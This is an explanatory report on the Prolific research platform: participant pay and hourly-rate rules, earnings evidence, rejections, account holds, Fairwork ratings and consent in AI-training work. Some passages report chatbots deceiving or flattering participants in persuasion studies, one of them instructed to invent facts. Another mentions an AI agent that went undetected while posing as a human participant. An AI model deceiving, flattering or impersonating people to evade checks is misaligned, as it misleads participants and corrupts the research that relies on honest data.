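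Participants' politeness is a smaller problem when comparing groups, because they didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human and so had about the same reason to oblige both. The finding that AI persuades better than people is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much it persuades. AI-written answers are probably a minor problem too, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and AI assistance seems to be uncommon on Prolific.

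### When studies mislead or upset people

Researchers can't study persuasion and flattery without exposing people to them. If 19% of the chatbots' claims in the 2025 study were inaccurate, participants received roughly 89,000 inaccurate claims, or nearly one per conversation. One version of the model had instructions to invent facts. The participants had consented, and ethics boards at Oxford, MIT and the AI Security Institute had approved the study.

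People can't be relied on to notice falsehoods. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. Debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what they did, is therefore an important protection. The Google DeepMind studies ended with a video, a written explanation and a required quiz to check that participants had understood. Cheng and colleagues told people whether they had talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot, and that its stance wasn't a real judgment of them.

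Debriefing is harder when a study concerns participants' own lives. Someone who was told for eight rounds that they were right about a falling-out may still believe it after learning that the chatbot was instructed to agree. The researchers limited the risk by asking about fairly minor conflicts, and the effect on willingness to make amends was small. But with hundreds of participants in each group, a few may have put off an apology they would otherwise have made.

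Ethical limits also restrict what the studies can show. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they measured lower-stakes behavior, such as whether people would commit a little money. Researchers can't safely use paid volunteers to test whether a model that can talk someone out of a small sum could also talk them out of their savings.

Publishing the conversations also carries risks. Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM's conversations for personal details and released them under coded IDs, but they say some privacy risk remains, especially because people talked about religion, abortion and their relationships. The AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share most transcripts from its 2026 persuasion experiments because they contain personal data and could be used to train a more persuasive model. The team instead published its measurements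 and 24 example conversations, so outsiders can check the statistics but not most of what the chatbots told people.

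## What participants are paid

Customers set participants' pay, but Prolific requires at least £6 or $8 an hour, excluding the platform fee, and recommends at least £9 or $12.

The minimum was £5 or $6.50 from 2014 until April 2022, when Haycraft Mee (2022) announced an increase to £6 and called it "long overdue". She added that Prolific wasn't meant to be anyone's main source of income. The minimum was still £6 in November 2026. Customers setting up a study also see how their reward compares with what the people they want to recruit are usually offered, but they can ignore this.

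### How Prolific works out the hourly rate

The reward is a fixed sum, so the hourly rate depends on how long the study takes. Prolific uses the customer's estimate until people start to finish. After that, Prolific uses the median completion time, so that a few people who leave the survey open over lunch don't distort the result:

hourly rate = reward × 60 ÷ median time in minutes

A study advertised at £1.50 for 10 minutes pays £9 an hour. If the median participant takes 15 minutes, it pays £6.

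Participants in this study earn £6 an hour, a third less than the advertised £9, but the customer owes them nothing more because £6 meets the minimum. Prolific recommends topping up to the original rate but doesn't require it. If the median time were 18 minutes, the rate would be £5 an hour and the customer would have to raise the reward to £1.80. Restoring the £9 rate would take a reward of £2.70.

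Prolific shows participants the actual pay rate next to the intended one, which limits the harm from a low time estimate. However, the first participants can see only the intended rate.

If a study falls below the minimum, Prolific emails the customer, who has 22 days to pay the difference, even if it is only a penny. Prolific suspends customers who don't pay and keeps track of those who repeatedly underpay. Customers can't count bonuses or prize draws towards the minimum. In a study with several waves, each wave must meet the minimum.

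Prolific's pay rule uses the median completion time, so it doesn't guarantee the minimum rate to the half of participants who take longer. Someone who needs 25 minutes for the £1.50 study earns £3.60 an hour, although the study meets Prolific's rules. Yet Prolific's sign-up page, *Get paid to change the world*, promises participants "a minimum of $8.00 an hour per task". Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) also warn that flat rewards can be unfair when completion times vary a lot.

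UK law deals with the same problem for employees on piecework. Their employer must either top up slow workers to the minimum wage or set a rate at which an average-speed worker earns 20% more than the minimum. If Prolific applied the 20% rule to its £6 hourly minimum, the 15-minute study would have to pay about £1.80 instead of £1.50.

Participants sometimes take much longer than a study is meant to last. Shortly before the 2022 increase, a participant called yupiteru complained in *Prolific Academic Survey Alerts*, a thread on a consumer forum, that a 15-minute study paying £2.13 had taken more than half an hour. That is less than £4.26 an hour, below even the old £5 minimum. One slow completion doesn't prove that the study underpaid by Prolific's definition, so slow participants can earn less than the minimum even when a study complies.

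### Unpaid time

The hourly rate covers only the time people spend inside a study, not the time they spend finding studies, reading descriptions and waiting for new ones to appear. A participant who earns £9 an hour in studies but spends 20 unpaid minutes searching for each paid hour earns £6.75 an hour overall. On studies that pay the £6 minimum, the same person would earn £4.50 an hour.

For *'Neither work nor leisure'* (2023), Muldoon and Apostolidis surveyed 1,189 people in the UK who did small online tasks on the crowdwork sites Prolific, Mechanical Turk or Clickworker. Nearly half said they spent at least 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. People on Prolific and Clickworker spent less unpaid time than those on Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a browser extension that alerts people to new studies, so they don't have to keep checking the page, but they still need to be free when an alert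 comes.

Customers must pay people they screen out at least £0.10, which covers one minute at £6 an hour. If it takes three minutes to find out that someone doesn't qualify, that person earns £2 an hour. Customers can now screen participants out partway through a study, although an older Prolific help page, *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*, says they can't.

Cantarella and Strozzi found that platform workers across Europe worked more when time spent searching for tasks lowered their hourly earnings. The workers may have been trying to reach the same weekly income.

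### Comparison with minimum wages

Prolific's minimum has fallen a long way behind the UK's main adult minimum wage:

| | Prolific's minimum | UK adult minimum wage | Prolific's minimum as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | £5.00 | £6.31 | 79% |
| April 2022 | £6.00 | £9.50 | 63% |
| April 2026 | £6.00 | £12.71 | 47% |

The recommended £9 an hour is about 71% of the current minimum wage. A participant who spends 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour would need tasks paying nearly £17 an hour to earn the minimum wage.

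Prolific's $8 minimum compares better with the US federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 since 2009. However, 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour would reduce the $8 to $6. Many states set their own minimum wage, and in 2026 it is $16.90 in California and $17.13 in Washington, both well above even Prolific's recommended $12.

Minimum-wage laws protect employees and, in the UK, some other workers who aren't fully independent. They don't normally cover the self-employed, and Prolific treats participants as self-employed people who choose their own tasks and hours. A court applying employment-status law might or might not agree with that label.

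### What participants earn in practice

The best evidence on earnings comes from Adamo and Cantarella's *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026). They recruited 1,632 British participants between December 2024 and May 2025 and asked them to copy their earnings from Prolific's records for the last week in which they had worked. The 1,377 who did so had earned, on average, £22.01 from 13.4 tasks, or about £1.64 a task. They had expected to earn about £30.

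Their hourly earnings are much harder to establish. They reported working about 9.5 hours that week, which would mean they earned only £2.33 an hour and took 42 minutes to do a typical £1.64 task. But the standard deviation was 14.6 hours, so a few people with very long hours probably pulled up the average. The same people expected to earn about £16.50 in two and a quarter hours, or roughly £7.30 an hour, when asked to imagine a session without breaks or waiting. That is only an expectation, but it is a more believable rate for time spent on tasks.

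Prolific says its average pay was just over £12 ($15) an hour in 2023. It doesn't say whether it averaged across studies or across hours worked, and a modest number of well-paid specialist studies could raise the figure considerably. Prolific gave Adamo and Cantarella the average hours and hourly pay of all its active participants for each week of their study. It could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing those figures regularly, along with the median.

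Yearly earnings are easier to estimate. The people who shared their records had completed an average of 834 approved tasks in 2.7 years, or about £500 a year at £1.64 a task. The 2025 average of about 40 hours a person gives a similar figure, £480 at £12 an hour. Both estimates are rough, but they are consistent with 79% of the people in Adamo and Cantarella's sample having another job.

Muldoon and Apostolidis found much lower earnings in January 2022. Of the 510 Prolific participants they surveyed, 60% said they earned less than £10 a week and 37% said they earned less than £2 an hour. The weekly figure is plausible, since Adamo and Cantarella accepted only people who had been active in the past month. The hourly figure is doubtful, and many people were probably guessing. Prolific's minimum was then £5 an hour, so someone paid that rate would have to spend 90 unpaid minutes for every paid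 hour to average £2.

The same doubt applies to the survey's best-known result, that 95% of people across the three sites earned less than the UK minimum wage. The broad conclusion is probably right, though, because the minimum wage was £8.91 an hour at the time and Prolific's customers could legally offer little more than half of that.

Earnings were already low on Mechanical Turk when Prolific was a young company. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2016), 52% of Mechanical Turk workers reported earning less than $5 an hour, and the platform was a primary source of income for 25%. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) used records of individual tasks, which are more reliable than people's estimates, and put the median at $3.18 an hour and the mean at $6.19. Earnings were lower when it also counted the time people spent searching for tasks, doing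 work that customers rejected, or starting tasks they never submitted.

### Pay for AI work and experts

Prolific has no separate minimum rate for AI work. It advises customers to pay more for difficult tasks and for people in well-paid professions, but it doesn't suggest how much more. The clearest published rate is the £9 an hour paid to participants in HUMAINE, Prolific's own chatbot ranking. Prolific recommends that rate for any study, and it is a quarter less than the average hourly pay the company reported for 2023.

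Doctors and lawyers are unlikely to judge chatbot answers for £9 an hour, so expert projects must pay more. But White, the chief operating officer, gave Asplund no rates for Prolific's AI Taskers or domain experts, or for rivals such as Surge AI and Handshake. She did say that one of the real tests of companies that sell human data was "what are participants being paid?" That is a good test, and Prolific could set an example by publishing its median pay for general studies, AI Taskers and each group of experts.

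Participants' pay may depend on how the customer buys the work. In an ordinary study, Prolific's fee rises with what participants are paid. If a lab buys a finished project at a fixed price, every extra pound for participants comes out of Prolific's margin, though the company may still pay well because it needs skilled people to come back.

### Does higher pay improve the data?

Prolific tells customers that higher pay improves data quality, citing a controlled experiment by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023). They randomly assigned 225 people to four groups, with pay at about the US minimum wage or twice that. Prolific reports that higher pay also reduced drop-out, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference.

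The experiment supports paying well above Prolific's $8 minimum, which is close to the lower rate it tested. It doesn't show whether a customer who already pays $12 would gain anything by paying $15. With only about 56 people in each group, it could also easily have missed a modest benefit from better instructions.

Pay also affects who takes part. *Unlocking Insights into Prolific* (Aksoy and Nevo, 2025) reports strong correlations between participants' economic and social characteristics and their reservation wages, the lowest hourly rates at which they would take part in a study. A badly paid study can therefore end up with an unusual sample even if everyone answers carefully. Recruiting more participants at the same low rate wouldn't fix this, because people with higher reservation wages would still not take part.

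To avoid the problem, Prolific says, the research suggests paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 for 30-minute studies, since most people expect a higher hourly rate for longer work. Both figures are above the $12 that Prolific recommends on the same page, and $16 is double its minimum. A customer could follow all of Prolific's rules and still pay too little to get the mix of people it wants.

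The pay participants consider acceptable also depends on the platform. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that, for studies that ask people to come back several times, workers wanted an average of about $13 an hour on Mechanical Turk, about $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka, another crowdwork site. One possible reason is that Prolific displays an hourly rate for every study, which may teach people what to expect. When Adamo and Cantarella showed people one of Prolific's suggested rates and then asked how much they would like for five minutes' work, the average answer was £1.12, or over £13 an hour.

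Participants say they give worse answers when the pay seems poor, according to Prolific's *How much should you pay research participants?*. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who want higher pay have a reason to say so. Prolific also has an interest in the conclusion.

Higher pay doesn't stop people from using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found more ChatGPT use in better-paid studies, though customers often pay more for long or difficult tasks, where using a chatbot is most tempting. Good pay may make people more willing to concentrate, but studies still need checks for AI use.

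### What researchers can afford

Most academics have a fixed grant, so higher pay means fewer participants. Suppose a researcher has £2,000, before VAT, for the 20-minute sleep study:

| Hourly rate | Cost per person, with the academic fee | Participants | Margin of error for a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.00 | £2.67 | 750 | 3.6 points |
| £9.00 | £4.00 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| £12.71 | £5.65 | 353 | 5.2 points |

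Careless answers reduce the advantage of paying £6. If a third of the 750 people answered carelessly, the researcher would have 500 usable responses, the same number as at £9 with no careless answers. The loss is unlikely to be that large on Prolific, so a researcher who cares only about precision has good reason to pay less. The stronger arguments for £9 are that lower pay risks an unusual sample and is less fair to participants.

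Some universities also cap payments, as Prolific notes in its advice to customers. They worry about undue inducement, offering so much money that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. This is a serious concern for a drug trial, but much less so for a questionnaire about sleep at £12 an hour, a rate most people could earn in an ordinary job. It matters more when labs ask people to look at disturbing material, though low pay is a poor way to protect them, since it mostly attracts people who need the money.

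A better argument against very high pay is that it attracts fraud. People sometimes lie to qualify for better-paid work, as Peer and colleagues found when they offered a follow-up study to people of the wrong age. Higher pay also makes AI agents more profitable to use. The undetected agent that Grace Zhang's team commissioned cost $6.23 a run, which is too much for ordinary studies but would leave a large profit on an expert task paying $50. Customers who need experts can't avoid this by paying less, because the real experts would leave too, so they need stricter checks on the studies that pay most.

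### Is the minimum fair?

Prolific defends its pay on the grounds that it has a minimum at all, shows participants the hourly rate and makes customers correct underpayment. White told Asplund that the company had focused on fair pay from the start and that "we never look to cheaper labour markets to fill studies". She said Prolific would rather run smaller studies than recruit large numbers of people in lower-paid countries, where fair pay might suffer.

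That differs from companies that move work to wherever people will accept the lowest pay. But £6 an hour would be good pay in many poorer countries, so Prolific's policy also keeps out people who would gain a lot from the work. And Prolific has less need for cheaper labour markets because its customers can pay British adults less than half the minimum wage.

Critics compare the minimum with what employers must pay. City A.M.'s *Internet jobs for less than £4 per hour*, a report on research by Muldoon and Apostolidis and the think tank Autonomy, described microwork as exploiting thousands of people in Britain. Some public bodies set themselves a higher standard. The Scottish Government's guidance, *Research*, requires its studies to pay participants at least the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate that campaigners base on the cost of living. That was £13.45 an hour outside London in 2025–26,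 more than twice Prolific's minimum.

The usual reply is that participants are adults who can turn down a bad offer. Many have other income. Half of the people in Muldoon and Apostolidis's survey also had full-time jobs, according to the University of Exeter, and 59% were satisfied with the work. In interviews, several people described it as a hobby or a way to fill spare time. One participant in Adamo and Cantarella's experiment counted emojis for over seven and a half hours, longer than anyone else, and said they enjoyed it.

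But satisfaction was lower among people who relied on microwork as their main income, as 9% of the Prolific participants did. Muldoon and Apostolidis argue that people accept low pay partly because they don't see microwork as real work, and need to learn to expect the same protection as other workers.

Adamo and Cantarella also found that people often don't notice bad pay. In the emoji experiment, where the rate was always on the screen, people worked about 11% longer when it was 10% higher than they expected. In their ordinary week on Prolific, the same surprise changed their hours by only 3–4%, though people who remembered their earnings accurately reacted about as strongly as they had in the experiment. The researchers didn't test whether paying attention causes the stronger reaction, but they warn that platforms can gain from temporary pay cuts that go unnoticed. If many participants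 don't notice when a study pays less than it promised, they can't respond by avoiding that customer's studies, so an enforced minimum matters more.

Prolific's £6 minimum is hard to defend given its own average. If customers really pay about £12 an hour on average and few offer less than £9, raising the minimum to £9 would cost most of them nothing. If many offer less than £9, the average is a misleading guide to what participants earn, and a higher minimum would help the people on those studies.

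## Rejections, account closures and participants' rights

Prolific's £6 minimum applies only to work that the customer accepts. If a customer rejects a submission, the participant earns nothing for it and gets a mark on their record that can exclude them from later studies. Prolific can also suspend or close the participant's account.

### When customers may reject work

Prolific's *Who should I reject?* gives customers these rules:

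| Customers may reject people who | Customers may not reject people who |
|---|---|
| skipped an essential question that the survey marked as compulsory | took too long |
| failed an attention check (more than one in studies of five minutes or longer) | scored badly on one of the customer's own measures |
| clearly made no effort, such as typing gibberish instead of a paragraph | ran into a technical fault they didn't cause |
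| finished exceptionally fast | entered no completion code, or the wrong one |
| failed an authenticity check, if the answers also look clearly inauthentic | gave a different answer when the customer repeated a screening question |

A psychologist can leave a slow or inaccurate participant out of the analysis but still has to pay them. The rule on skipped questions should rarely matter, since survey software normally prevents participants from skipping compulsory questions.

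Prolific tells customers to read any answers its software has flagged, listen to the participant's explanation and ask its staff if they are unsure. In *Why was my submission rejected?*, it tells participants only that a customer who concludes they used AI will reject the work.

Some customers also get the rules wrong. An online guide from the Goldenberg Lab, a research group, tells staff to reject anyone without a completion code, although Prolific forbids rejecting people for that reason. One guide can't show how common such mistakes are. Prolific makes customers reject submissions one at a time and caps the number of rejections in each study. A customer who wants to exceed the cap must send Prolific the questions and the answers it objects to. These limits should prevent mass rejections, but not individual unfair ones.

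### What a rejection costs

A rejection lowers the participant's "Prolific Score" and may keep them out of later studies, according to Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?*. Prolific removes people who get too many rejections. Croissant (2021), in *Why participants get banned*, described the limit on Prolific's website only as "a certain percentage".

A rejection lowers a new participant's approval rate much more than an experienced participant's. Someone with 1,000 approvals would still have a rate of 99.9% after one rejection. Someone whose first submission is rejected needs 19 approvals to reach 95% and 49 to reach 98%, and researchers often set their filters at about those levels. Participants in Adamo and Cantarella's study averaged about six approved tasks a week. At that pace, it would take about three weeks to reach 95% and eight to reach 98%. It would probably take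 longer in practice, because the rejection reduces the number of studies available.

Customers rejected only 0.5% of submissions in 2025, but someone who does 300 studies a year would still get one or two rejections if they were spread evenly. Careless participants presumably get more. One participant on a consumer forum reported that, in 1,138 surveys, they had two rejections that seemed unfair. In one case, they had truthfully answered that they didn't follow a certain brand on social media, and the survey ended there. Prolific doesn't allow customers to screen people out that way without paying them.

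### Requests to return a study

A customer can instead ask the participant to return the submission, which doesn't harm the participant's record but usually means they lose the reward. Prolific accepts several reasons for asking, including an unfinished study, a technical problem, a missed interview or two failures on a fair comprehension check. In some of these cases it asks customers to consider partial payment but doesn't require it.

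The participant can refuse a request to return a submission. But if they don't reply within seven days, the customer can send evidence to Prolific's staff, who can return the submission themselves.

A participant who agrees to a request they think is unfair loses the reward, say £1.50. Refusing could lead to a rejection, in which case they would lose the same money and have reduced access to studies for weeks. Many people would sensibly give up the money even if they expected to win a dispute. A dishonest customer could exploit this to get answers without paying, since the answers stay in its own survey software. Prolific requires a valid reason for each request, but it may not learn of a false one unless the participant complains.

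Prolific doesn't compensate participants when a customer's survey breaks. It tells them to return the study immediately, because they won't be paid for waiting.

### Disputing a rejection

A participant who disagrees with a rejection first messages the customer, who has seven days to respond. After that, the participant can open a dispute through the chatbot on Prolific's help site. Prolific then checks the rejection against its policy. If the participant wins, they receive the reward and the submission counts as returned, so it no longer harms their record. If they lose, they may not get a separate notice, and the decision is final unless they produce new evidence.

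That condition is hard to meet, because the participant's answers are in the customer's software and participants don't normally keep copies. The chatbot replaced a Google form, and Prolific advises people who used the form and never heard back to submit their case again, which suggests that some disputes went unanswered.

Prolific asks participants to contact it before they contact a university or its ethics board, the committee that approves research on people. An ethics board would be slow to settle a dispute over £1.50, but it has power over the customer and is independent of Prolific. Commercial customers may not have an ethics board. Prolific's own mediators work for a company that earns its money from customers. Prolific could show that they are impartial by publishing the share of disputes that participants win.

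### Holds and bans

Prolific usually starts with a temporary restriction when it wants a participant to improve their work. According to Prolific's *Why is my participant account temporarily restricted from accessing studies?*, a banner shows them what triggered the restriction, how long it will last and what happens next.

An account hold is more serious. Prolific's *Why is my participant account on hold?* lists the usual causes as a breach of the terms or inconsistencies that automated systems find in account details. Participants can appeal a hold.

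Prolific's software also places an automatic hold when it detects a VPN or similar service. Prolific warns in *PEC-AB-0003 error* that a workplace, a university, public Wi-Fi or an ad blocker can trigger the hold. The participant has to contact support and confirm that they understand the rule. Banks's promise that Prolific won't ban existing participants for a VPN alone may still be true, but participants can't work while on hold.

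Prolific also puts customers' accounts on hold for underpaying, rejecting work unfairly, screening people out improperly or collecting details that identify participants. In *Why is my researcher account on hold?*, the company tells customers that a hold is "temporary and reviewable" and that many end after a conversation. Prolific has a commercial reason to be patient with customers, because they bring in its revenue, whereas it can easily replace any one participant from a waiting list of a million or more people.

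Prolific can also close inactive accounts. After 12 months without activity, or an "extended period" on the waiting list, people get an email and have two months to log in. If they don't, Prolific deletes the account and they lose any money left in it, according to its *Data Deletion Notice FAQ*. Privacy is a good reason to delete old profiles, but it doesn't explain why people should lose money they have earned.

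### Fraud control and honest participants

Each of these controls stops some fraud but also excludes some honest people. In early 2021, Prolific accepted only participants whose internet providers were on a list it trusted. Croissant admitted this shut out some good participants with smaller providers, and promised the company would review the list slowly to avoid letting the fraudsters back in.

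Croissant also reported that support staff reversed bans for an average of 133 people every three months, when Prolific had about 140,000 active participants, and took this as a sign that the checks were accurate. But the reversals should be compared with the number of bans. If Prolific had banned 1,000 people in those three months, 13% of the bans would have been mistakes. If it had banned 10,000, 1.3% would have been. Neither figure includes wrongly banned people who never appealed.

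Even a small error rate adds up for someone who takes many studies. If a check wrongly flags a share *f* of honest submissions, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* submissions is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Prolific claims a 0.6% false-positive rate for its LLM check. At that rate, an honest participant would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag in 100 studies that used it. For the bot check, with a claimed rate of at most 0.04%, the chance would be at most about 4%. These estimates assume that mistakes fall at random, but they probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with unusual computers.

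Disabled people are at particular risk of wrongful rejection. Prolific advises against using the bot check in studies that require assistive technology, because it may wrongly flag participants. But a blind person using a screen reader may take an ordinary study where the check is on. A customer who rejects that person's work under the 100% Human Guarantee saves the reward and still receives double the cost as credit, so it has little financial reason to give them the benefit of the doubt.

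Prolific won't reveal all its checks and thresholds, because cheats could use them to get around the system. Someone with several accounts could indeed change one thing at a time and learn from each explanation what the software had detected. But Prolific could keep its thresholds secret and still tell participants what type of problem led to a hold, as it already does when it detects a VPN. A person who can see the full evidence could then review any appeal. Cheats would learn a little more, but honest participants would know what to dispute.

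### Fairwork's ratings

The best outside assessment of these rules comes from Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. It gives online work platforms up to two points on each of five principles. Its researchers read the platforms' policies, question managers and survey workers. They award a point only when they find evidence for it, so a missing point doesn't prove that a platform behaves badly.

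| Principle | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair conditions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair contracts | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair management | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair representation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Fairwork's *Prolific (Cloudwork)* doesn't give a year for the earliest of these scores, but that score fits the project's first ratings of such platforms, which covered 17 companies and are described in Fairwork's *Work in the Planetary Labour Market* (2021).

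Prolific earns one of Fairwork's two pay points because customers deposit the money in advance and it has a process for unfair rejections. It has never earned the other, which requires most workers to make at least their local minimum wage. It earns the points for conditions because of its safety policies and its waiting list, which reduces competition for studies. It gained both contract points in 2022 after writing a plain summary of its terms and starting to give participants 30 days' notice of changes. Fairwork (2022) also praised its new penalties for customers who reject work unfairly.

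Fairwork's two management points depend on fair treatment in disputes and disciplinary decisions. Prolific lost both in the ratings by Fairwork (2023), which didn't explain why. Prolific still had a policy against discrimination, but Fairwork also wanted evidence that platforms consult workers before changing how they allocate work. Prolific later explained its disciplinary rules more fully and made appeals easier to find, but Fairwork (2025) restored neither point. The low score seems fair, because a participant can lose a dispute without hearing about it.

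No platform received the point for collective bargaining in the 2022, 2023 or 2025 ratings. Several earned the point for recognising workers' right to organise, but Prolific did not. Clickworker, another rated platform, has signed a voluntary code of conduct, so its workers can take disputes to an independent ombuds office. Prolific could offer something similar without giving up control of its fraud checks.

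Fairwork ranked Prolific first among 15 platforms in 2022, joint first in 2023 and sixth among 16 in 2025. Prolific fell in 2025 because other platforms improved. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance site, went from 1 point to 8 after making 14 changes, mostly to its written terms, and Fairwork cautions that someone still has to check whether the changes work in practice. The ranking therefore partly reflects whether companies have adopted Fairwork's wording. The much larger gap between Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which scored zero in all three years, is more informative.

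### Are participants workers?

Prolific treats participants as self-employed. Its rival Amazon Mechanical Turk is more explicit, and its *Participation Agreement* classifies workers as independent contractors, not as employees of Amazon or the customer.

A participant who thinks they are owed money may struggle to work out which company owes it. Prolific's *Specialized Participant Terms*, which apply to people it accepts into a special group, are an agreement with Prolific Research Technologies Ltd. The customer offers the reward, and the customer's own contract may be with Prolific Academic Ltd or the American subsidiary.

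The argument that participants are self-employed is strong for someone who fills in a few questionnaires a week, because they choose their studies and hours, and refusing a study doesn't count against them. It is weaker for an AI Tasker whom Prolific has trained, put on a long project and supervised through several stages of review. Courts usually look at how people work in practice as well as what the contract calls them, so they might classify the two differently.

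The EU Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, could apply to some Prolific participants because it covers online work as well as jobs such as food delivery. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It protects people who work in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so Prolific's British headquarters wouldn't exempt it. But most active participants live in the UK, the US and Canada, where the directive doesn't apply.

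The directive requires courts to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls and directs their work. Most Prolific participants would probably fail that test. The more useful provisions also cover self-employed people, giving them rights over their data and a right to information about automated decisions. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account, which would be hard to reconcile with Prolific's automatic VPN holds.

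Prolific could argue that taking part in research isn't work, in line with White's claim that the company has never been a labour marketplace. That argument might succeed for a psychology questionnaire, but it would be much harder to defend for a week of labelling video clips. The outcome may also differ between countries.

### Disturbing material and consent in AI tasks

Safety work can expose people to material that few questionnaires contain, such as violent images or a model's abusive replies. In 2023, Fairwork noted that Prolific advised customers against "anything you think the participant might be uncomfortable doing". Taken literally, that wording would rule out much red teaming, so participants on such tasks depend on clear warnings and the freedom to leave. By 2025 the company had extended its safety guidance to all studies.

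Participants who leave a study early can lose pay for work they have already done. For example, someone who finds the material upsetting 20 minutes into a half-hour task that pays £6 can return the study without harming their record, but they give up about £4 unless the customer chooses to pay for the completed work. Prolific already lets customers pay by time for some studies. Making this compulsory for disturbing tasks would remove the financial pressure to continue.

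Consent is also less straightforward when participants' answers train a commercial model. Prolific meets Fairwork's contract standard, which requires platforms to encourage customers to explain how they will use people's work. The standard doesn't require customers to name the company or the model. On other platforms, Fairwork found people who had recorded videos of themselves without knowing whether the customer would use the videos to train AI.

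In July 2023, Prolific changed its terms to let customers request audio, images and video from participants, according to an archived copy kept by ToS;DR, a project that reviews websites' terms of service. Customers normally know participants only by their Prolific IDs. The UK government's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*, used for a Prolific contract, forbids the buyer from seeking direct identifiers such as names. But a coded ID does little to protect participants' anonymity if the customer also has video of their faces.

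Prolific tells customers to delete the data of anyone who withdraws consent. Deletion works for a survey, but once a company has trained a model on someone's answers, deleting those answers doesn't remove their influence on it. Participants would have to know about the training beforehand to make a real choice about taking part.

According to the UW College of Engineering's *Prolific user agreement*, the University of Washington's privacy and procurement offices also have "major concerns" about Prolific's terms and use of data, and the company hasn't signed the university's privacy agreement. The college still lets its researchers use Prolific if their department's chair approves. Universities often object to suppliers' standard contracts, so these concerns are a reason for caution more than evidence of misuse.

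### Conditions at other AI training platforms

A communications expert who had worked for a company that hires specialists to train AI described harsher treatment to bianet, a Turkish news site. She asked to remain anonymous because of confidentiality clauses in her contract, and said the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. She also said the project's workforce tripled and her paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three in her last two weeks. This is only one account, and confidentiality clauses make it harder for others to confirm or dispute it.

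The lawsuits are better evidence that such complaints are widespread, although most claims remain unproven. Workers have accused Surge AI of withholding wages. bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, intrusive screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing content. Mercor faced several lawsuits that month after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

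Prolific's pay rules are fairer than those allegations describe, since it sets a minimum and makes customers correct underpayment. But it lets customers pay nothing when someone runs out of time. People who time out probably don't count towards the median completion time that Prolific uses to check hourly pay, because they never finish. A customer that sets a very short limit could therefore avoid paying its slowest participants and keep their times out of the calculation.

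Prolific's authenticity checks are less intrusive than screenshots of a whole computer, because they track behaviour within a survey, such as mouse movements and tab switching. However, its identity checks involve some of the same sensitive information that leaked from Mercor. According to SurveyPolice's consumer guide *Prolific Reviews and Features*, the outside company that checks participants' documents uses them only to verify accounts. A breach could still expose those documents.

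### Digital twins

Participants may soon face a different question about consent. A digital twin is an AI model built from a person's data to answer questions as that person would. Researchers could then put new questions to the twin without paying the person to take another study. In the November 2026 survey by Prolific, the 3,046 participants, 72% of whom expected synthetic data to leave fewer studies for people, also gave their views on twins:

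| Participants' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with someone making a twin from their data | 74% |
| Would feel less valued if twins became common | 81% |
| Would consider allowing a twin under the right conditions | 51% |
| Consider it essential or very important to be able to review and correct their twin | 84% |
| Want to own their twin, alone or jointly with its maker | 82% |
| Think they should get at least half of the revenue from it | 74% |

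Prolific sells the human answers that digital twins would replace, so it benefits from showing that people dislike twins. Its participants would also lose income to them, and 93% of those surveyed agreed that trustworthy research needs real people. The survey is therefore good evidence of what Prolific's participants want, but it doesn't help much in judging whether twins work. Gordon, of Prolific, says most of the evidence shows synthetic data to be less accurate than its sellers claim.

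When participants had to choose between different sets of conditions, the amount and structure of the payment influenced their choices most, even though they had also considered control very important. This suggests that many people would accept a twin for the right payment.

Asking for half the revenue is modest, since participants already receive 70–75% of what customers pay at Prolific's list prices. But a twin's answers would probably cost much less than a person's. If a customer paid a tenth of the usual price for them, a participant with a half share would need 14 or 15 twin studies to earn as much as from one ordinary study.
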